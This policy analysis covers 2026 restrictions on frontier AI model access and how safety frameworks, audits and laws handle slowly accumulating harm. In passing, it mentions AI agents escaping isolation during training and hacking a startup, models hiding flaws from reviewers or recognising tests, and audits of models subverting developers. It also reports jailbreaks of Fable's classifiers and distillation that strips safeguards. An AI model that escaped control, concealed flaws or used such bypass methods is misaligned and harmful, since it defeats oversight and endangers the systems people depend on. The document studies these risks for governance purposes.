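Access restrictions are easier to study than slow harm because developers announce when the restrictions start and end. Several began and ended in 2026, so researchers can see how long each lasted and what changed it.

| Restriction | Began | Ended | Length | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, approved partners only | 7 April | 9 June | 63 days | Anthropic released a public version with classifiers |
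| Hidden limits on Fable 5's abilities | 9 June | By 10 June | About a day | Researchers and developers complained |
| US suspension of Mythos 5, for selected US organisations | 12 June | 26 June | About 14 days | The government approved them |
| US suspension of Fable 5, for everyone | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days | The government lifted its controls |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted partners only | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | OpenAI released it publicly |
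| Cyber abilities of the Mythos models | 7 April | In force on 30 November | 237 days so far | Anthropic added ways to qualify |
| Advanced cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | In force at last report | Unknown | OpenAI gives verified users more |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | In force at last report | Unknown | Unknown |

Every restriction on a whole model that has ended lasted nine weeks or less. The restriction on Mythos's cyber abilities has already lasted nearly four times that long. There are too few cases for a useful average, and averaging only the restrictions that have ended would give too low a figure because it would leave out those still in place.

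### From 50 partners to the public

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave organisations responsible for important software a head start on finding flaws in that software. HaystackID, a legal data company, dates the launch to 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations had access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners probably got much of their early use free.

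On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the project would expand to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) called the new safeguards robust enough for general release. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests.

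Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in under three months. The statement of 2 June makes the change look even faster, but the safeguards must have existed in some form by then, because testers spent thousands of hours testing them in the weeks before the launch. Either the statement was already out of date, or Anthropic decided that week that its safeguards were good enough.

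Partners who had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5 on the day it came out, so their approval carried over to the new model. Anthropic was a little stricter in October, when it moved Glasswing members to its top access tier without reapproval, but only for models they already used.

One restriction was much shorter-lived. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company retreated after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic was more open in November, when it disclosed that it had held back the 5.2 models' progress in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic did this during training. The limit therefore applies at every access tier, including to vetted customers.

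### Government control of the customer list

On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

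The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

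The report concerned Fable's classifiers, which Mythos customers did not depend on. They lost access anyway because the order covered both products, and some were presumably in the middle of repairing flaws. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a first group of US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put their number at around 100. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

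Before Fable came back on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

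Anthropic argues that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. That is a reasonable objection to an order that did not explain what the company had to fix. Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria:

1. how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools;
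2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
4. how easily others can find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work.

The order at least showed that a widely used commercial model can be shut off within a day. Unlike OpenAI's research pauses, it interrupted a product people were paying for, but Anthropic withdrew the product only because a government required it.

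The US government has continued to influence the customer list. Anthropic reviews applicants for its top tier with US officials, and other countries have noticed who gets access. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. The June expansion included India, although Anthropic did not name the recipients.

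### More ways to reach Mythos

After the restoration, Anthropic widened access to Mythos by approving more organisations to use it directly and by building products that give customers the model's findings without giving them control of the model.

In early June, Anthropic's code-scanning service, Claude Security, used public models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced on 21 August that the service now included Mythos 5, and it has since moved to Mythos 5.2. Enterprise customers don't need cyber vetting to use the service, but they can't ask Mythos to attack something. This seems a sensible trade, because giving more customers access is less dangerous when they can do less with the model. In October, Anthropic also began offering open-source projects free scans with its strongest models.

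Direct access grew through the vetting programme. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme and opened all three tiers to applications (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). On 30 November, it extended Mythos 5.2 to approved American public bodies through an Amazon cloud service that US citizens operate (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Approved customers can use the model there on work covered by US arms-export rules.

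Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but the Glasswing programme had about 200 organisations in June. If Anthropic approved 200,000 customers and one in every thousand approvals was a mistake, it would admit 200 unsuitable customers.

### OpenAI and Google

In June, the US government was concerned about OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group on 26 June and to the public thirteen days later, on 9 July. That may be enough time to find and fix obvious problems, but it is too short to learn about lost skills or hidden flaws.

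OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to OpenAI's September announcement, looser cyber safeguards are available only through a separate access programme. The company has since added GPT-6 Cyber and also restricts that model's cyber abilities. A headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes GPT-6 Cyber as able to find and exploit security flaws.

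The result is close to Anthropic's arrangement, with a general product for everyone and a cyber product for approved users. On a test of multi-stage cyber operations, Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61 per cent and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3 per cent, but the two developers' models attempted different tasks, so the scores do not show which model is stronger.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, as 9to5Google reported. Anthropic's November comparison uses another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, possibly because Argon was still hard to obtain or because Carbon was the more relevant competitor.

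### What the early partners found

Anthropic justified the restriction mainly as a way to give defenders a head start. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws rated high or critical. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 6,202 such flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

The later total of 129,000 verified flaws of all severities came from only 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. This is roughly the result if all 200 or so members found as many flaws on average as those 33. The estimate could be too high if the organisations with the most flaws to report were also the most willing to respond.

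Some partners also reported large time savings. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days. The firm says this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws. Anthropic published both accounts while promoting its models, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical customer gets.

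Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted around 1,550 newly published high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June and 2,500 in July. The previous monthly record, from before Mythos, was about 500. These counts give the partners' numbers some independent support and make them hard to dismiss as marketing. But OpenAI was running similar efforts, so the increase can't all be attributed to Mythos, and the counts cover published flaws rather than repaired ones.

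The 63-day head start looks short for repairing flaws, since by October the number of patches released was only about 7 per cent of the number of flaws found. Fable's classifiers effectively extended the head start. Besides preventing new attacks, they protect systems whose known flaws have not yet been patched.

Confidentiality terms limited what Glasswing partners could share, which led to a dispute. Keeping a flaw secret until a patch exists is normal, because attackers could exploit the details if they were published. However, many companies run the same code, and those outside the programme cannot defend themselves against a flaw they have not heard of. Anthropic reports that partners shared information and best practices with one another from the first weeks, but this mainly helped organisations already in the programme.

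### How the capability spreads without an escape

An approved customer can pass a model's benefits on to its own customers. Data Ingenious, an Indian company that makes an e-mail platform, announced in November that it had access to Mythos 5.2. Its chief executive wrote the next day that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers". This claim is the company's own, and it did not disclose its access tier or what it had run. If it uses Mythos only to repair its e-mail software, its customers gain protection without gaining a dangerous tool, which is the kind of benefit the programme is meant to spread.

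Ordinary models also catch up with restricted ones. By early October, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public for everyday work, had overtaken the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two of Anthropic's cyber tests. With its safeguards off, Opus rediscovered 81.3 per cent of a set of known software flaws, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos. It also did better on multi-stage cyber operations, by 67.6 to 61.7 per cent. Mythos 5.2 regained the lead on both tests, although Mediasat reports that Anthropic, in a footnote, rates it roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations. Guarding one model carefully makes little sense if the safeguards on the company's cheaper models are weak, which is a good reason for the vetting programme to cover all of them.

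Competitors can use permitted access to copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It claims that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. A distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many attempts to collect the same amount, which is a serious obstacle, but perhaps not for a well-funded company with many accounts.

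The classifiers should keep most dangerous cyber answers out of the copied data. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity directly to its general skill with complex software. If that is right, a developer who copied enough of Fable's ordinary programming ability might get some of the cyber ability too. This is speculative, but it is a drawback of selling the same underlying model to everyone, because vetting customers for the restricted product does not stop distillers from using the public one.

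Other developers may independently reach the same level and publish their models' weights. The UK AI Security Institute placed such open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. Counted from 7 April, that lag would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November, but an average lag may not hold for an unusually large advance. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards.

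For less advanced work, the gap has already closed. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models able to reproduce the demonstration that led to the June suspension.

On these estimates, restricting a model protects only the most recent few months of progress. Anthropic can keep a restriction for years by applying it to each new model, but the abilities it first restricted will be available elsewhere by then. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

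### Why Fable blocks fewer requests

Anthropic's safeguards may have become good enough to justify wider access, or the company may have accepted more risk to sell more. Blocked requests fell by about 55 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which is the strongest test case of these two explanations.

Anthropic had good reason to expect a large fall in blocked requests without any loss of safety. In June it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this a safety margin, made it wider for Fable than for any earlier model, and said it would narrow it later. If Fable 5.2 still catches every harmful request that its predecessor caught, at least 55 per cent of the old blocks were false alarms, which is plausible given the width of that margin.

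Anthropic also had commercial reasons to loosen access restrictions. HaystackID reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing the day before it expanded Glasswing in June. Anthropic described the conservative tuning as a way to release Fable "both safely and quickly". The list price of Mythos has fallen by 68 per cent since April, probably because Anthropic wants customers to use it much more. None of this shows that Anthropic lowered its standards. The June suspension also gave it a commercial reason to keep them high, since another embarrassing jailbreak could take the product off sale again.

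A count of blocks cannot distinguish the two explanations. In this invented example, Fable 5.1 blocks 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful.

| Requests blocked | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2, if the classifiers became more accurate | Fable 5.2, if they became too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless | 980 | 430 | 440 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |

Both versions of Fable 5.2 block 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and ordinary users would be equally pleased with either. But the looser version lets through ten harmful requests that Fable 5.1 would have stopped.

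Press reports differ on what the figure counts. Help Net Security and Mediasat apply it to all blocks, while Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* and Business Today apply it to unnecessary ones. If Anthropic counted only unnecessary blocks, the fall is an improvement by definition, but the figure then depends on someone's judgment of which blocks were unnecessary.

Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. If these two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of the old total and about four-fifths of the reduction. Most of the loosening was therefore in cybersecurity, the field that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

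Some of the fall may be unrelated to the classifiers. Anthropic expanded its vetting programme a month before Fable 5.2 appeared, and security professionals who moved to Mythos would have taken many of the most frequently blocked requests with them. This could explain part of the fall only if the company compared the two models on different weeks of use, rather than on the same requests.

The loosening in biology has been larger over the longer term. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene in 85 per cent fewer medical or biology questions than its predecessor. If the two figures measure similar things, a further 40 per cent cut leaves about 9 per cent of the original interventions. Fable 5.2 also passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, whereas Fable 5 used the older Opus 4.8, so a blocked user may now get a better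 answer, which the number of blocks does not reflect.

Correction of an overly wide margin is the likelier explanation for most of the fall, because Anthropic described the margin and its drawbacks for users before it had any reduction to advertise. Commercial pressure probably affected how quickly the company made the correction. Anthropic's claim that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones still needs a direct test. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but the classifiers are separate systems.

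An independent tester could run the same harmful requests through both versions of Fable and count how many each lets through. With about 2,300 requests per version, the tester would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent in the share let through. The test set should include new jailbreak attempts as well as plain requests, and Anthropic should not see it in advance.

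## What safety frameworks, auditors and laws require

Developers and legislators wrote most of the current rules on advanced AI to prevent sudden catastrophes. A company can follow nearly all of them without anyone counting the flaws in work its customers have accepted, or checking whether the customers' engineers can still find those flaws. The main exceptions are some duties to update risk assessments and a broad definition in European law. Their effect on harm that builds up slowly depends on how companies and officials apply them.

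### What counts as severe harm

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if its risk meets five criteria:

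1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale described above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with older tools such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

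Slow harm usually fails the last criterion. It could still qualify if nobody could undo it, but engineers can, at least in principle, patch hidden flaws and relearn lost skills. Even if one company could do this, 200 companies that need the same few specialists at once may not be able to. Slow harm also fits the second criterion badly, because it depends on how much of the model's work customers accept and how well they check it, and tests of the model alone can't measure that.

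OpenAI set a high threshold for listing a risk so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and it has other safeguards for smaller harms. That is a sensible reason to keep the list short. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company handles persuasion separately, through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

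OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its numerical threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss "arising from a single incident". This is one example within a broader definition, so the text does not formally exclude harm from many incidents, but it is the only figure in the definition. If 200 customers each lost $10 million over two years because of flaws in patches the model wrote, the total would be $2 billion, but each loss would be a hundredth of the threshold.

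On a plain reading, the two documents treat the four slow harms as follows.

| Slow harm | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws pile up in accepted work | Outside, unless a model sabotages safeguards | Honest mistakes outside; a model's ability to hide flaws from experts inside |
| Users lose skills and become dependent | Outside | Outside |
| Advice steadily shapes beliefs | Outside | Strategic manipulation only |
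| Advantage collects among those with access | Outside | Outside |

The ability to hide flaws appears in a loss-of-control tier that OpenAI calls exploratory. Tests for this ability could also be useful for slow harm, because expert reviewers who miss a flaw that a model wrote deliberately may well miss an accidental flaw of the same kind.

The 2026 framework covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, including vetted customers, and some internal use. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Every six months, it also decides whether to update its report on its most capable models that fall under EU law. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, although hidden flaws can double while the model stays the same. A separate provision calls for an update if new uses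 materially increase the risk, which could cover growing volume, but only if somebody measures the effects of that growth.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in which the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 version. The company's list of safety announcements, *Safety*, shows no replacement between 7 October and 9 November.

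Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and judges its own compliance. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the text does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and therefore "isn't much of a commitment". It is also unclear how many people now do this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

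Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to first confirm that the risk has changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. Both companies' commitments can therefore weaken under competition. Anthropic's risk reports would still be a good place to publish how many planted flaws its customers' reviewers catch, because readers could compare the figures across reports.

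### A safety case for one vetted customer

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that Anthropic's earlier policy called for an "affirmative case" that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. This is close to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) links to deployment in a given context.

The context matters a great deal for a restricted product. Suppose a developer approves a security firm that will use its model to write patches for five banks. A short safety case might look like this, with invented numbers:

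1. **Claim.** For six months, staff will stop at least 95 per cent of any escapes within an hour, and the firm will leave no more than about 16 hidden flaws in the patches it delivers.
2. **Setting.** Twenty engineers use one version of the model on the test networks of five named banks. They deliver at most 1,000 patches a month.
3. **Evidence about escape.** The developer stages 60 harmless escapes without warning, and staff stop all of them within the hour. If the true success rate were below 95 per cent, a perfect score would have less than a 5 per cent chance.
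4. **Evidence about slow harm.** An independent audit finds flaws in 2 per cent of the model's patches. The firm's engineers catch 184 of 200 planted flaws, or 92 per cent. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as low as 87 per cent, so the case assumes that they miss 13 per cent.
5. **Expiry date.** The case lapses after six months, or as soon as the developer changes the model.
6. **Conditions for withdrawal.** The developer suspends access if staff miss a real escape, if the firm delivers more than 1,000 patches in a month, or if a repeat test finds that engineers catch fewer than 85 per cent of planted flaws.

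The limit of 16 comes from the fourth step. Each month the firm would miss 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.13 = 2.6 flaws, or about 16 in six months if nobody repairs any.

A written argument is easier to challenge. A sceptic might suspect that planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones. If engineers missed real flaws at twice the assumed rate, about 31 would remain. The sceptic might also ask whether the staged escapes resembled anything the model would do.

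The whole programme can be unsafe even if the safety case for each customer is sound. If 200 customers each left 16 hidden flaws, there would be 3,200 in total, and every individual safety case would still hold. The developer would need another safety case, with its own limit, for all the customers together.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should explain why their systems are safe enough, but its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. In the restricted market, those companies often choose the clients and run the systems.

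In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described several kinds of argument that a developer could make, such as that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe or that control measures are strong enough to prevent one. They judged arguments from isolation to be strong but expected them to scale poorly. The escapes of 2026 are consistent with that assessment, which was made before agents worked for days on live networks. However, the assessment concerned catastrophe, and even a perfectly isolated model could write all the hidden flaws in the example.

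### OpenAI's proposals for training

OpenAI tried to bring safety cases into its own work after the September escape. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. The Indian Express reports that developers would also check training data by hand, attack every service a model could access, and set "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise tests.

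OpenAI concedes that full safety cases are still an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed. An AI developer may have had the latest model for only a few weeks, without the years of experience with similar parts that an aircraft engineer can rely on.

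The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff or customers. Extending them to a restricted product would require information that training does not produce, such as how much work customers accept and how much of it they check. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz is unsure whether the proposals would be enough but thinks fully carrying them out would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

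Writing down assumptions has already had one modest benefit. OpenAI had recorded those behind September's training run, so investigators could tell that the isolation had failed but the monitoring had not.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and prove that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would set it partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's. Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not show whether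 people were still checking its work, for example whether a bank's engineers had stopped reading patches.

### Outside assessors and the White House accord

The four organisations OpenAI admitted in November are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part is the best documented. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

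OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal weakens a conclusion. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. The terms are still better than those of many private audits, because readers will learn which questions Apollo could not assess.

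All four of Apollo's claims concern misalignment, and the first assessments focus on training and internal use. An assessor looking for slow harm would need a vetted customer's code and review records, which OpenAI could not share without the customer's agreement.

OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which it signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Its reported commitments cover each company's own governance, so an auditor could examine restricted products but might never visit a customer.

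Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Common measurements would do more than shared reporting procedures to reveal harm that develops slowly.

### What the laws require

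California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied to large developers since January 2026. They must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The act counts selling to vetted customers as deployment, so it covers restricted products. But its definition of catastrophic risk, from which OpenAI's framework takes its single-incident test, requires a single incident involving something like a weapon, a serious crime or a loss of control, so the combined harm from many ordinary mistakes would not qualify.

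New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. Faster reporting helps mainly after an escape. An audit law such as Illinois's could help more because auditors can check for problems before an incident, but only if the audit covers the work that customers accept.

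The EU's AI Act has the most room to cover harm that builds up slowly. It defines a systemic risk as one that can spread at scale among the companies that build on a model, and that significantly affects the European market through the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Similar flaws in patches at 200 customers could meet that definition even if no single incident were large. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

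| Measure | Binding? | Start | Internal or restricted use | Would anyone have to look for slow harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No, a company policy | April 2025 | Both | No |
| White House accord | No | September 2026 | Depends on the auditor's remit | No |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | By contract | November 2026 | Internal use first | No |
| California's act | Yes | January 2026 | Both | No, because of the single-incident test |
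| New York's act | Yes | January 2027 | Restricted products, as deployments | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Restricted products sold in the EU, some internal use | Possibly, if the Commission asks |

Developers have interpreted the European definition more narrowly than its wording requires. OpenAI's compliance summary lists four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission could ask for evidence about accumulated flaws, but a developer that starts collecting it only when asked will probably have no baseline.

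### The case against heavier rules

Safety requirements are already slowing research. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said in August that researchers could not proceed until training runs met the new standards, "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). eWeek expects the added computing cost to make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. If so, heavier rules could leave fewer companies in control of restricted products, which would worsen one of the slow harms.

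OpenAI also cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. That is a good argument against rules that bind only cautious companies, but it supports having rules that bind every company rather than no rules.

Delay can also harm defenders. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. If a longer review had delayed the model by three months, attackers might have found some of those flaws first. But maintainers already have far more reported flaws than patches, so a delay may do little harm if the model only finds more flaws, though it could do a lot if the model produces reliable patches.

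A law that required official approval of each safety case would also give the government power over who may buy the model. The June directive shows the risk, since it cut off defenders for reasons that had little to do with how they used the model. Legislators could avoid this by requiring developers to publish measurements without giving officials a veto over customers. Officials would then have less power to stop a dangerous sale, so the choice depends on whether legislators worry more about careless developers or arbitrary government.

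A duty to measure slow harm would take up engineers' time. If a customer planted 200 flaws twice a year and each took an hour to write, track and remove, the work would take 400 hours a year, about a quarter of one engineer's time. That is roughly 1 per cent of a 20-person team's time, but 12 per cent for an open-source project with two maintainers. Across 200 customers, the total would be 80,000 hours a year, the work of about 47 engineers. A regulator could reduce the burden by exempting small users and testing a random sample of the rest. It would also have to let someone other than the customer choose the flaws, because a customer that wanted to keep its access could plant easy ones.
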